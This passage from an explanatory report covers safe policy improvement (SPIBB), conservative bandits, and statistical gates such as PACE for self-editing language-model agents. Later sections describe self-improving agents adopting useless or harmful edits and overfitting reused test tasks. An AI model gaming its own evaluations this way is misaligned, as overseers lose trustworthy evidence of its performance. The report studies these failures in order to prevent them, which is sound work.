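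The error limits are also wide. With 25 states, 4 actions and δ = 0.05, Petrik and colleagues' formula limits the total error in the next-state probabilities to about √(50/N) after N visits to a state-action pair. The total error cannot exceed 2, so the limit is useful only after about 13 visits to a pair. Reducing the limit to 0.1 takes about 5,000 visits.

### Copying the old policy where data are thin

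Laroche and colleagues' method, SPIBB, avoids the hard optimisation with a simple rule: where the log has too little data on an action, take that action exactly as often as the old policy did. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Count how often each state-action pair appears in the log.
2. Mark a pair as uncertain if its count is below a threshold N.
3. Estimate the environment from the frequencies in the log.
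4. In each state, copy the old policy's probabilities for the uncertain actions. Give all the remaining probability to whichever well-sampled action has the highest estimated return.
5. Recalculate the estimated returns under the new policy, and repeat step 4 until the policy stops changing.

Suppose the old support agent handled 1,000 damaged parcels with 700 replacements, 200 refunds, 80 offers of store credit and 20 transfers to a human, and that the threshold is 50. Transfers fall below the threshold, so they count as uncertain and the new policy still transfers 2% of cases. If refunds have the best estimated return among the other actions, it offers refunds in the remaining 98%. An ordinary learner might transfer every case if all 20 transfers went well.

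Laroche and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy is worse than the old one by no more than

ζ = [4V / (1 − γ)] × √[ (2/N) × ln(2 · |X| · |A| · 2^|X| / δ) ] − G

In this formula, V is the largest possible return, |X| is the number of states and |A| is the number of actions. The discount γ makes each step's reward count slightly less than the previous step's. G is the gain the estimated model predicts for the new policy. The estimated model is close to the truth where data are plentiful, and the new policy copies the old one where data are scarce, so an error in the model there can't lead it to favour a bad action.

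### Eight million visits per action

The theorem holds for any threshold, but a low threshold allows a large loss. Laroche and colleagues also give a count that is enough to keep the loss within a chosen ζ if every state-action pair reaches it:

N = [8V² / (ζ²(1 − γ)²)] × ln(2 · |X| · |A| · 2^|X| / δ)

In a small problem with 25 states, 4 actions, a discount of 0.95 and a maximum return of 1, a user might tolerate a loss of 0.1 and a failure probability of 0.05. The first factor is then 8 / (0.01 × 0.0025) = 320,000, and the logarithm is about 25.6. Their product is about 8.2 million visits to each state-action pair, or 820 million recorded steps if the old policy visits all 100 pairs evenly. The theorem for SPIBB has a larger constant and would require about 33 million visits per pair when the estimated gain is zero.

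The count is this large mostly because the tolerated loss is small and the horizon is long. Halving ζ quadruples the count, and raising the discount from 0.95 to 0.99 multiplies it by 25. Requiring greater confidence has much less effect, since cutting δ from 5% to 0.5% adds only about 9%.

Nobody has this much data for such a problem, so researchers treat the threshold as a tuning parameter. Laroche and colleagues used values such as 20 in their grid experiments. With a threshold of 20, the theorem allows a loss of 128 minus the estimated gain, although no policy in this example can score more than 1. The theorem is still true, but it doesn't exclude any policy, so the evidence for SPIBB at practical thresholds comes from experiments.

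### Results on a grid

Laroche and colleagues' main test used a grid of 25 squares, which a simulated agent had to cross from one corner to the other. The agent moved in the chosen direction 75% of the time and slipped in another direction otherwise. The old policy had an expected return of 0.4, and the best possible policy had 0.6. The researchers generated a log, trained a policy on it and measured the policy's true return, repeating this 100,000 times. They reported the mean return over all runs and over the worst 1% of runs.

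Ordinary learning improved on the old policy on average, but its worst runs did far worse than the old policy, sometimes even with large logs. The old policy took some actions so rarely that the log contained them only once or twice, and a lucky result could make a bad action look excellent. With SPIBB, even the worst 1% of runs generally did at least as well as the old policy. They fell slightly below it only when the threshold was low and the log contained just ten attempts.

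Settings that work well in practice can have weak formal guarantees. In the comparison, the 2015 reweighting method was nearly safe in the worst 1% of runs, but it performed best at δ = 0.9, where the guarantee allows a bad policy nine times out of ten.

A variant of SPIBB can take an uncertain action less often than the old policy did, but never more often, so it can drop an action that looks bad before it has enough data to be sure. The theorem does not cover this variant, but it was safer and better on average in most of the experiments. One exception was an experiment where the log came from random actions. The old policy's choices are usually better than chance, and a random log doesn't contain that information.

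SPIBB's advantage also depends on how good the old policy is. On randomly generated problems with a poor old policy, ordinary learning was safe and improved faster, because almost any change helped. When the old policy was close to the best possible, only the SPIBB methods avoided serious losses in the worst 1% of runs.

For larger problems, Laroche and colleagues replaced exact counts with approximate ones based on similarity between states. In a simulated helicopter task, where positions and speeds never repeat exactly, each recorded action counted as a partial visit to nearby states. An ordinary neural-network learner did worse on average than the old policy. The SPIBB version did better on average, and with a threshold of 8 or more it also did better in the worst 10% of runs. Distance is a sensible measure of similarity in this task because a helicopter behaves much the same if it starts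 a metre to the left, but the improvement theorem does not cover approximate counts.

### Pooling data and blocking dangerous actions

Later work reduces the data requirement by using what the developer already knows. On an icy grid, for instance, the developer may know that the chance of slipping is the same on every square. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (Engelen, Pérez and Suilen, 2025) combines the counts of all state-action pairs that have the same probabilities. The developer has to know which pairs match, but not what the probabilities are.

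In two of their test problems, a grid and a biased game of rock-paper-scissors, pooling reduced the data needed by a factor of more than 100. They also removed actions whose best possible outcome was worse than the guaranteed outcome of another action. This step requires no data, and on some problems it reduced the data needed by a similar factor. But even if all 100 pairs in the 25-state example shared one set of probabilities, the pool would still need 8.2 million visits, or 82,000 per pair.

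Pooling also spreads mistakes, since a wrong estimate affects every state that shares it. In three problems, some runs did worse than the old policy, and the losses were larger with pooling than without. Raising the threshold from 200 to 1,000 reduced these losses in rock-paper-scissors. Engelen and colleagues note that every loss stayed within the theorem's bound, but on a taxi-driving problem that bound allowed a loss of about 2,895 points relative to the old policy.

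Another weakness of SPIBB is that it copies the old policy in unfamiliar states, even where the old policy is dangerous. More data on the new policy's favoured actions can't fix this. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) adds a shield, which is a filter that removes risky actions. The developer lists the unsafe states and specifies which moves between states are possible. The method then uses the log to estimate a range for the probability of each move, and calculates the worst-case risk of reaching an unsafe state after each action. It removes actions whose risk is above a chosen limit, even if the old policy took them.

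The largest test was a maze with two moving ghosts and about 118,000 states. At every log size, the worst 1% of runs with the shield were better than the average run without it. Galesloot and colleagues used SPIBB thresholds of only 3 to 7. After three visits, their formula gives a margin of at least 0.7 on either side of an estimated probability, so when the logs were small, much of the shield's benefit probably came from the list of unsafe states and the map of possible moves.

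With the shield, the guarantee means that the new policy should be about as good as the *shielded* old policy, which may earn less than the original if the shield has removed a risky but profitable action. The risk limit applies to each action separately and covers only risk from the current state onward, not risks the agent has already taken. In states where no action meets the limit, the method allows those that come closest.

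### Logs from a language-model agent

The support agent's state is the whole conversation so far, together with the order and the contents of its memory. A log of 100,000 conversations may contain almost no exact repeats beyond the opening message. Nearly every logged state-action pair then appears only once, so SPIBB with any useful threshold copies the old agent almost everywhere, and the guarantee holds only because the agent hardly changes.

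The developer could count similar conversations together, as in the helicopter task, but similarity is a less reliable guide for texts. "The parcel has arrived" and "the parcel has not arrived" differ by one word but call for different actions. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a reason not to rely on a standard measure of similarity in meaning, since observations that differ only by a negation can look alike but lead to entirely different results. Shielding is also difficult here, because nobody can list every unsafe conversation or map which conversations can follow which.

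Reweighting doesn't need states to repeat, but language models write their actions one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the product of ratios has very many factors. Suppose a small prompt edit makes each token either 10% more or 10% less likely, at random. The average squared ratio is 1.01 per token, which compounds to about 20 over 300 tokens. It then takes about 20 logged conversations to provide as much information as one conversation collected with the edited prompt. Over 3,000 tokens, it takes about nine trillion.

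The same collapse occurs with real logs. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Lee et al., 2026) compared language-model treatment policies with clinicians' recorded decisions. For the main policy, 500 patient records had an effective sample size of 1.9, and one patient carried about two-thirds of the total weight, even after the ratio was capped at each step, which affected 47% of the steps. Lee et al. present these figures to show how hard such evaluation is in general, since their own estimates came from a different method that fits a model of later outcomes.

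Liu and colleagues tested whether reweighting could at least rank agents correctly. They made better and worse versions of several agents by mixing in random actions, then tried to rank the versions using another agent's logs. The weights spanned 16 to 30 orders of magnitude. Plain importance sampling tended to rank the versions backwards, with an average rank correlation of −0.61, where +1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance.

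Some methods for training language models avoid the long product by correcting each token separately. But *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) explains that this corrects only the choice at each recorded point, while the conversations leading up to those points still come from the old policy. For example, if an edited support agent asks for a photo in its first message, the log won't contain the customer's reply.

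Gonuguntla (2026), in *The Replay Gap*, measured how quickly a log goes out of date in this way. The experiment stopped software-repair agents partway through a task, rebuilt the environment and let a different model continue. When the switch came 30% of the way through, only 3% to 8% of the later steps in the original log still matched what happened. Predictions from logs were wrong in all five cases where either the prediction or the real run was a success. The agents were weak, solving at most 3% of their tasks, and switching models is a bigger change than most prompt edits. However, one of the two models often diverged from its own log even when it continued the same task without a switch and with random sampling turned off.

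Importance sampling and SPIBB both require the probability that the old policy would take each action. For SPIBB, the developer can estimate this from the log, as Galesloot and colleagues do, following *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019). But this requires the same states to recur in the log. Companies that sell access to a language model often don't reveal the probability of each response, and Liu and colleagues add that the old version may no longer exist. With an open model, the developer can calculate the probability of a logged reply under both the old and the new prompt. Even then, if the old agent always chose its most likely reply, the log has no evidence about any other reply. It also has no evidence about any new tool that a self-edit adds.

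Some newer methods don't use the ratios. *OTROPE* (2026) matches a new model's responses to old responses that already have ratings. This should work well only if similar responses deserve similar ratings. Liu and colleagues train a model to simulate the environment's replies and let the new agent interact with the simulation. Their method ranked agents much better than importance sampling did, with an average correlation of 0.82, though most of the rankings involved only five versions of an agent. They give no bound on the total error, so the method can help pick the best candidate but can't guarantee that it is no worse than the old agent.

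### Falling back and abstaining

SPIBB's central idea still works when applied to kinds of task instead of exact states. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the old harness and uses the edited one only for kinds of task with enough evidence that it helps. All other tasks go to the frozen copy, so their difference from the baseline is zero by construction.

In the previous section, an edit told the support agent to ask for an order number first. The agent then solved 30 more returns a week but 40 fewer other tasks. Using the edit only for returns would avoid that loss and raise the weekly total from 600 solved tasks to 630. A small test could provide evidence for this narrower change. If the edited version solved 65 of 100 test returns and the old one 50 of 100, the 95% lower bound on the gain would be between three and four percentage points.

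For the protection to hold, the frozen copy must not share memory with the edited agent, because a bad lesson could reach it that way. The system must also recognise returns reliably, since other customers lose out if it sends them to the edited version. If the owner makes a separate decision for each of ten kinds of task, keeping the total failure probability at 5% leaves 0.5% for each decision.

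The long product of ratios also disappears if the developer treats the choice of harness as the only action. If the developer randomly sends half of the returns to each version, every conversation with the edited agent has a weight of 2, however long it is. But this method needs conversations with the edited agent, which the old agent's log doesn't contain.

The rule "keep the old version unless the lower bound is high enough" transfers even more easily, because it is sound for any valid bound, including one from fresh tests. The old log can still help to choose what to test. In the 2015 method, the search for a candidate could be unreliable without weakening the guarantee, because the final test used separate data. Liu and colleagues suggest something similar for language-model agents, which is to rank the candidates from logs and then try the leading ones in a small number of real runs.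 If the support agent proposes ten edits, its owner could use the log to discard eight and divide both the test budget and δ between the other two. A poor ranking might make the shop miss a good edit, but it wouldn't raise the limit on the chance of adopting a harmful one.

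## Exploring while staying close to the baseline's earnings: conservative bandits

To learn about an action missing from its log, such as offering store credit, the shop has to try it on real customers, and some of them may get worse help than before. Conservative bandit methods allow such trials but limit how far the system's total reward can fall behind the baseline's at any point.

In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among options called arms and sees only the reward of the arm it plays. Regret is the total reward the learner misses by not playing the best arm every time. Standard algorithms keep regret low in the long run, but they try every arm early on, including very bad ones.

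Wu and colleagues single out one arm as the default, with average reward μ₀. They require that after every round t,

(sum of the average rewards of the arms played so far) ≥ (1 − α) × μ₀ × t

Here α is the share of the default's earnings that the owner is willing to risk. For an agent with fixed weights, the default arm could be the unchanged harness and the other arms edited versions of it.

### Nine default plays for one trial

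Suppose the default earns 0.5 per round and α = 0.1, so the required total rises by 0.45 each round. Each default play adds the extra 0.05 to a budget. An untested arm might earn nothing, so trying it once could use up 0.45 of the budget, which takes nine default plays to build up. In general, each trial requires (1 − α)/α default plays, whatever the default earns. With α = 0.01, a trial requires 99.

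An arm can be worse than the default and still add to the budget. One that earns 0.47, for example, adds 0.02 per round.

Wu and colleagues' algorithm, Conservative UCB (for "upper confidence bound"), keeps this budget without knowing what the other arms earn. In each round it works as follows:

1. Calculate a confidence interval for each arm's average reward from its results so far.
2. Pick the arm with the highest upper bound. This favours arms that look good and arms with few trials.
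3. Value every past play, and the proposed one, at the lower bound for its arm. Subtract the required total.
4. If the result is zero or more, play the chosen arm. Otherwise, play the default.

The intervals are wide enough that, with probability at least 1 − δ, they all contain the true averages in every round. When they do, the real budget is at least as large as this pessimistic estimate, so the constraint holds. A single δ therefore covers the whole run, whereas the 2015 method for logged data has to divide δ among its updates.

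The ratio of nine default plays to one trial applies only at first. Suppose the default is known to solve 50% of tasks and the only alternative is a new prompt that solves 60%. With δ = 0.05, and a confidence interval adapted from Wu and colleagues' simplest formula for outcomes of 0 or 1, the lower bound on the prompt's success rate stays at zero for about the first 15 trials. As the bound then rises, the algorithm applies it to all past trials, so the earlier ones also count for more. If the observed success rate matches the true one, the algorithm stops returning to the default after about 135 trials and 290 default plays. The table shows how these numbers change with α.

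| α | Default plays for each early trial | Default plays in total | Solved tasks given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4 | 95 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 290 | 29 |
| 0.05 | 19 | 740 | 74 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 4,700 | 470 |

The last column compares the algorithm with using the better prompt from the start.

### Why α = 0 rules out exploration

With α = 0, the required total rises by exactly what the default earns, so playing the default never builds up a budget for exploration. The algorithm therefore can't try an arm that might be worse, even once.

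Allowing an algorithm a small fixed loss relative to the baseline doesn't help much. Lattimore (2015) showed in *The Pareto Regret Frontier for Bandits* that if an algorithm never loses more than B relative to one chosen arm over n rounds, it can lose about nK/B relative to some other arm, where K is the number of arms. Ignoring constant factors, an algorithm with two arms and a million rounds can limit both losses to about 1,000, but reducing one to 100 raises the other to about 10,000. If B stays constant as n grows, the other loss grows in proportion to n, so the algorithm may never learn to use a better arm.

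The room to explore can come from elsewhere:

- The learner may see what every arm would have earned. A small trading program can calculate at the end of the day how its other strategies would have done. Lattimore notes that in this setting, protecting one option costs very little. A support agent can't do this because each customer sees only one reply.
- The owner may already have an arm that beats the default. Its surplus can pay for trials of other arms.
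- The default may itself choose at random among the arms, so that following it already produces evidence about all of them.

### The price of the constraint

When α is positive, the constraint allows a loss of αμ₀n relative to the default. Substituting this for B in Lattimore's result suggests a regret of about K/(αμ₀), which does not depend on n. Wu and colleagues prove that in some bandit problems, any algorithm that knows the default's reward and meets the constraint has regret at least on the order of K/(αμ₀) or √(Kn), whichever is larger.

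Conservative UCB comes close to this limit. Its regret is at most of the order

√(nKL) + KL/(αμ₀)

where K now counts the arms other than the default and L is a term that grows roughly with the logarithm of n. The first part is the regret of ordinary UCB, so the constraint adds a separate cost on top of it.

A simpler method, BudgetFirst, plays only the default until it has saved enough to cover the worst-case regret of an ordinary bandit algorithm, then runs that algorithm without further checks. BudgetFirst's worst-case regret is about √(nK)/(αμ₀), so the constraint multiplies the ordinary algorithm's regret by 1/(αμ₀). Ignoring constants and logarithms, with four alternatives, αμ₀ = 0.05 and a million rounds, the regret is 2,000 for ordinary UCB, 2,080 for Conservative UCB and 40,000 for BudgetFirst.

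The actual loss can be much smaller than the worst case. If the default is the best arm, returning to it loses no reward. If the default is nearly as good as the best arm and the remaining arms are clearly worse, the algorithm soon rejects those arms and loses little while building its budget.

The lower bound stays the same even if the constraint has to hold only at the end of the run. But in Wu and colleagues' simulations, where the default earned 0.5 and four alternatives earned 0.6 or 0.4, an algorithm of Lattimore's that applies the constraint only to the final total had lower regret than Conservative UCB because it could explore early. It broke the constraint in the early rounds, however.

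### Expected reward, actual reward and single rounds

Wu and colleagues' main guarantee concerns the average rewards of the arms played, but bad luck can make the rewards actually received lower. For example, if the default solves half of all tasks but fails to solve the first customer's problem, the shop has received 0 when the required total is 0.45. So even an agent that always plays the default can break a constraint on the rewards received.

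*A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (Du, Wang and Huang, 2021) gives a guarantee on the reward actually received, and it holds with certainty. The guarantee requires a default whose reward is known and constant, such as a bank deposit, or always stays within known positive bounds. A support agent that either solves a task or doesn't has no such default.

Their algorithm, GenCB, adds up the rewards it has received and makes the next trial if the total would still be high enough were that trial to return nothing. With a default that always returns 0.5 and α = 0.1, the first trial again comes after nine default plays. If that trial returns 1, GenCB can immediately make two more. Conservative UCB would count almost none of that reward, because its lower bound would still be zero after one success. This is one reason GenCB played the default less often and had lower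 regret in Du and colleagues' experiments.

Both guarantees are cumulative, so a system that has built up a large budget may treat a few people very poorly without violating either one. *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* by Moradipari, Thrampoulidis and Alizadeh (2020) instead requires the expected reward in every round to be at least 1 − α times the baseline's. If the arms were unrelated, this would rule out any arm that might fall below that level. Moradipari and colleagues assume actions can vary continuously, like the dose of a drug, and that expected reward is a linear function of the action. The algorithm can then explore by mixing the baseline action with a small random change.

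For example, suppose the baseline action earns 0.5, a random action could earn as little as −1, and α = 0.1. A mixture of 29/30 baseline action and 1/30 random action earns at least (29/30) × 0.5 − 1/30 = 0.45, which is exactly the required minimum. Over T rounds, Moradipari and colleagues' algorithm plays such mixtures about log T times, compared with about √T for an earlier method. The guarantee applies to expected reward, so an individual patient can still have a bad outcome.

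*Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* by Lin and Moothedath (2026) uses the same kind of mixing for many related tasks. The tasks share a few underlying features, so each needs less data of its own. But the analysis assumes that the actions' features behave like independent random draws. Lin and Moothedath acknowledge that this assumption is restrictive after the first stage, when the algorithm starts choosing actions by their estimated reward.

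Two prompts have no halfway point in this sense, but the shop could send each customer to the new prompt with probability 10%. The expected success rate in each round would then be at least 90% of the default's, even if the new prompt solved nothing. But the customers who got the new prompt would bear the full loss. A fixed split also doesn't adjust to the trial results, whereas Conservative UCB explores faster once the new prompt starts to look good.

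### Learning about many arms at once

Conservative UCB learns about each arm separately, so the reward it loses while learning grows with the number of arms. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2016) describes each action by a list of d features, which can depend on the situation. For the support agent, these might include the value of the order and whether the reply offers a refund. The expected reward is a weighted sum of the features, with the same unknown weights for every action, so trying one action can provide evidence about many others. The baseline can also choose a different action for each customer.

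The algorithm keeps a set of plausible weights. It picks the action that looks best under the most favourable weights, then checks the budget under the least favourable ones. Kazerouni and colleagues prove that it returns to the baseline only a limited number of times, however long it runs. The bound depends on the number of features, not the number of actions. In simulations with 100 arms and four features, the algorithm always met the constraint over the first 1,000 rounds, while the ordinary version broke it in a significant share of those rounds, especially when α was small.

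These methods first assume that the owner knows the baseline's average reward, but the algorithm can instead estimate it from the rounds in which it plays the default. Wu and colleagues compute a confidence interval for the default, as for any other arm, and use its upper end when checking the budget. Their regret bound barely changes, with one constant rising from 6 to 7. Kazerouni and colleagues' version still requires a known minimum for the baseline's reward, and its extra regret grows with 1/α² or somewhat faster.

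### Learning from comparisons

People often find it easier to say which of two answers they prefer than to score either one. *Conservative Dueling Bandits* by Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee (2026) adapts the constraint to this kind of feedback. In each round the system shows a user two items, such as two replies from a language model, and learns only which one the user preferred.

The usual budget test fails here because comparisons measure only differences in quality. If every reply became equally better or worse, users' choices would stay the same. Collecting more comparisons may therefore never improve a lower bound on the replies' total quality. Deb and colleagues give an example in which a learner using the usual test has regret that grows in proportion to time, even though it is given the baseline's exact quality.

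An item's score is its probability of beating the best item available, so the best item scores exactly 0.5. If the comparisons show that an item's quality is within c of the best, its score is at least 0.5 − c/4. The constraint is that the scores of the better item in each pair must add up to more than (1 − α) times the baseline's total.

Falling back to the baseline also needs a change. If the system showed the baseline's reply next to an identical copy, the user would choose at random and the system would learn nothing. Deb and colleagues instead pair the baseline with another promising item, chosen to give as much information as possible, so the system keeps learning. The pair always meets the constraint because only its better item counts.

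Their main simulation had 50 items per round, ten features and α = 0.05. Without the constraint, the learner's total score fell to 84% of the baseline's and stayed below the required 95% for about the first 100 rounds. The conservative version never fell below 99%. Over 10,000 rounds, its regret was 1.39 times that of the unconstrained learner. Always showing the baseline led to 3.5 times as much regret as the conservative version. Deb and colleagues used much narrower confidence intervals than their proof requires, so the proof does not cover these runs.

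Counting only the better item makes sense when the user can ignore the worse one. But a customer who sees one good reply and one that gives false information about a refund may act on the false one, and the constraint would not count this as a loss.

### Rewards that can change arbitrarily

Most of these results assume that each arm's average reward, or the rule that determines it, stays the same. In an adversarial bandit problem, rewards can change in any pattern, including one designed to mislead the learner. Wu and colleagues adapt their method to this case by adding up the rewards actually received and returning to the default whenever the next trial could break the constraint. The default's reward must still be fixed. The extra regret in their bound grows with 1/(αμ₀)² instead of 1/(αμ₀), so with αμ₀ = 0.05 that factor rises from 20 to 400. They don't know whether a better algorithm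 could avoid the increase.

Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm*, limit the loss relative to the baseline to a small total instead of a percentage. Their algorithm, DUET, chooses at random between the baseline and a learning algorithm, starting with equal probability. It compares the estimated losses of both with those of the best fixed option:

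- If the learner's excess loss goes over the current limit, DUET doubles the limit and restarts the learner with a smaller share of the choices.
- If the learner is within the limit but the baseline's excess loss is more than four times the limit, DUET restarts the learner with twice its previous share.

When the learner's share increases, its estimated losses are already well below the baseline's. These gains offset what the learner might lose in the next phase, so the expected loss relative to the baseline grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

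DUET requires the baseline to try every arm with some minimum probability, so its guarantee doesn't contradict Lattimore's result. The earlier support agent, which offered refunds in 20% of cases and replacements in 80%, meets this requirement. By Hu and colleagues' formula, DUET's expected loss relative to that agent is at most 54 solved tasks over a million cases. They also prove that if a baseline never plays some arm, keeping the loss relative to the baseline logarithmic can force a loss relative to the best arm of order T/log T, which is almost proportional to T.

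How much DUET improves on copying the baseline depends on how well it learns, and its guarantee for learning is much weaker. In the same example, the bound on regret relative to the best option is about 57 million when rewards can change arbitrarily and more than 6 million when they are steady. Both figures must still be multiplied by a constant that Hu and colleagues don't specify. No learner could lose more than one million tasks, so unless that constant is very small, the bounds don't guarantee any learning over this period. The protection also holds only on average over possible runs, and a particular run can lose more.

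### Prompt versions and memory as arms

The simplest way to use a conservative bandit with a language-model agent is to have it choose among a few finished versions of the agent's harness. Suppose the shop has the frozen harness and three edited prompts, all running on the same model. If the mix of customers is stable and one conversation doesn't affect the next, each version has a fixed average success rate and Conservative UCB's guarantee applies. A switch that turns a saved memory on or off can also be an arm, as long as the memory doesn't change.

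If the memory keeps growing, the agent behind the arm labelled "memory on" changes each week. It might solve 66% of tasks in October and 45% in December after storing a bad rule, so an average over both months would not match its performance in either.

When an arm's rewards change, the limit on losses can hold up better than the promise to find the best arm. The adversarial method of Wu and colleagues checks the budget using rewards already received and assumes the next trial will earn nothing, so it doesn't matter why an arm's rewards change. The method still needs a default with a steady reward. If the default's results vary by chance, the owner can apply the same test to expected totals and subtract a margin for luck.

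Finding the best arm is harder because playing the memory arm changes how good it will be later. An agent may need 500 conversations to build a useful memory, but if it does badly in the first 50, the algorithm may stop choosing it. The usual definition of regret doesn't count this as a mistake, because it compares arms by the rewards available in each round, given everything that has happened so far. For the same reason, a bound such as DUET's compares the agent with a baseline that serves the customers as they are now. If careless refunds have led customers to demand more, the baseline in the comparison faces those demands too, even though a shop that had never changed its agent would not face them.

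A cumulative limit can also react slowly. Suppose the frozen agent solves 60% of tasks and α = 0.1, so the required rate is 54%. An edited agent that solves 66% builds up 0.12 tasks of budget per conversation, or 1,200 over ten weeks at 1,000 conversations a week. If a bad rule then cuts its success rate to 45%, it uses up 90 tasks of budget a week, so the constraint holds for about 13 more weeks. An owner who wants an earlier response could cap the budget or reset it every week.

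The default's success rate can also go out of date. Once Conservative UCB has found a better arm, it stops returning to the default, so the owner no longer gets fresh results from the frozen agent. Permanently sending some customers to the frozen copy would keep the comparison current, but the total earnings lost by doing so would grow over time.

### New edits keep adding arms

The guarantee for Conservative UCB assumes a fixed list of arms, but an agent that edits itself keeps proposing new versions. Each version needs its own trials, and small or harmful changes take longer to judge than large improvements.

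This example uses the earlier default, which solves 50% of tasks, with α = 0.1 and one new prompt tested at a time. If the new prompt solves 51%, the algorithm needs about 1,000 trials and 1,000 default plays before it stops falling back to the default. If the prompt solves only 40%, the algorithm drops it after about 1,200 trials, and needs about 3,600 default plays to stay within its earnings limit. At 1,000 conversations a week, testing the slightly better prompt takes two weeks. Testing the harmful one takes almost five and solves about 120 fewer tasks than the default would have. If the agent proposes a new prompt every week, untested prompts will accumulate.

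A successful edit lets the agent try more edits later. A prompt that solves 60% of tasks earns 0.15 more than the required 0.45, three times the default's surplus. But the constraint still refers to the original default, so the agent can use this surplus to try a worse edit and lose much of what it had gained.

DUET doesn't solve the problem, because the frozen harness never uses the new versions and so gives no evidence about them. Kazerouni and colleagues' method allows new actions to appear in every round, provided the same weights determine the reward of all of them. Suppose the agent has proposed ten edits that can each be on or off. They make 1,024 possible harnesses, but if the effects of the edits add together, the learner has to estimate only 11 numbers: the original success rate and the ten effects.

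The effects of edits often don't simply add up. An instruction to ask for an order number and another to answer in a single message might each help alone but fail together. If the weighted sum is wrong, the set of plausible weights may contain none that describe the agent correctly, and the limit on losses is then no longer proven. It is safer to treat each complete harness as a separate arm and let only a few reach customers. The shop would then need a cheaper way to screen the rest, such as running them on saved tasks.

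## Testing each self-edit before keeping it

A developer can test an edit on saved tasks before any customer sees it. Usually, the agent or a second model proposes an edit, and a program scores the edited agent on a small set of tasks with known answers. The edited agent replaces the current one if it scores higher. In *PACE*, Shawn (2026) calls this rule greedy acceptance.

Greedy acceptance rejects any edit that scores lower than the current version. But a score on a few dozen tasks depends heavily on luck, and a self-improving agent may apply the rule hundreds of times.

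### How useless edits pass

Suppose the shop has 40 saved tasks, and an edit changes the support agent's wording but not its true success rate. The old and new versions will get different results on some tasks, say eight, and each is equally likely to favour either version. The edit passes if it wins at least five of the eight, which happens 36% of the time. An edit that lowers the true success rate by two percentage points wins about 45% of the disagreements and still passes 26% of the time. If the agent proposed 20 useless edits and tested each on fresh tasks, it would adopt about seven.

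A false commit is an adopted edit that doesn't improve true performance. If the edit lowers performance, it is also a harmful commit. False commits also occur with stronger models and with edits that go beyond simple prompt changes. Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, let agents built on DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen-3.8-Flash change several parts of their harness. Across three benchmarks, about 46% of the edits that greedy acceptance adopted were false commits.

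Most loops reuse the same tasks in every round, so an edit can fit those tasks specifically. For example, the agent might add a rule that settles one customer's saved complaint and helps nobody else. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) points out that standard tests assume the candidate does not depend on the evaluation tasks, which is no longer true once earlier results shape later edits.

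Reuse can also block edits. If the incumbent's true success rate would give 24 solved tasks out of 40, but it solved 28 by luck, the next edit has to solve 29 to replace it. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, call this possible effect lock-in. It might keep out good edits as well as harmful ones.

Hu and Tang had Qwen models rewrite their own instructions for tasks such as sorting bank customers' messages. In each round, the program compared four rewrites and adopted the best one if it beat the current instruction. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but only 4% to 39% of later rewrites improved on the current instruction. In runs with hypotheses fixed in advance, a loop that reused the same 16 tasks to compare rewrites ended with a score on those tasks 13 to 20 points above its accuracy on 600 separate tasks. With 256 reused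 tasks, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

A newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, started from an instruction that was already good. With 16 tasks, the gains measured within its loops averaged 12.5 and 14.1 points on two benchmarks, while accuracy on the separate tasks changed by −2.2 and 0.0 points.

### Betting on the candidate

PACE replaces greedy acceptance with a test that works like a series of bets. The test starts with a wealth of 1 and proceeds as follows:

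1. Run the incumbent and the candidate on the same task.
2. If both succeed or both fail, discard the task as a tie.
3. Otherwise, bet a fixed share λ of the current wealth on the candidate. Multiply the wealth by 1 + λ if the candidate solved the task, and by 1 − λ if the incumbent did.
4. Adopt the candidate as soon as the wealth reaches 1/α. If the tasks run out first, keep the incumbent.

Here α is the failure probability for a single decision. The running wealth is an e-process, a measure of evidence that the tester can check at any time without invalidating the test.

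Testing both versions on the same tasks ensures that neither gets an easier set. If the support agent solves about 60% of tasks and the two versions get different results on 20%, this paired test needs less than half as many tasks per version as testing them on separate samples.

Shawn uses α = 0.05 and λ = 0.5, so the candidate has to reach a wealth of 20. Each win multiplies the wealth by 1.5 and each loss halves it. Seven straight wins bring it to 17.1 and an eighth brings it to 25.6, so eight are enough. A candidate that loses once needs ten wins.

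| Losses | Wins needed | Share of disagreements won |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 91% |
| 2 | 11 | 85% |
| 5 | 16 | 76% |
| 10 | 25 | 71% |

### Why at most 5% of useless candidates pass

If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, it has at most an even chance of winning each disagreement. A wealth of W then becomes, on average, at most ½ × 1.5W + ½ × 0.5W = W. No rule for when to stop can raise the expected wealth above its starting value.

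Suppose 1,000 useless candidates each start with a wealth of 1, and each stops when it reaches 20 or runs out of tasks. Together they start with 1,000, so on average they finish with at most 1,000. No candidate can have negative wealth, so on average at most 50 of them, or 5%, can finish with 20 or more. Ville's inequality extends this argument to any α and any bet size below 1.

Because the argument holds for any stopping rule, the tester can check the result after every task and stop early. Doing this with an ordinary significance test would raise the error rate above 5%, since each extra check is another chance for a false positive.

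The proof doesn't establish how often good candidates pass. With bets of one half, wealth tends to grow only if the candidate wins more than about 63% of the disagreements. Suppose an edit fixes 12% of the support agent's tasks and breaks 8%. The edit gains four points overall but wins only 60% of the disagreements, so its wealth tends to shrink and more testing hardly helps. With bets of one fifth, its wealth would typically reach 20 after about 150 disagreements, or 750 tasks. Gao and colleagues' later gate also uses betting and lets the size of each bet depend on earlier results.

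### PACE on small Qwen models

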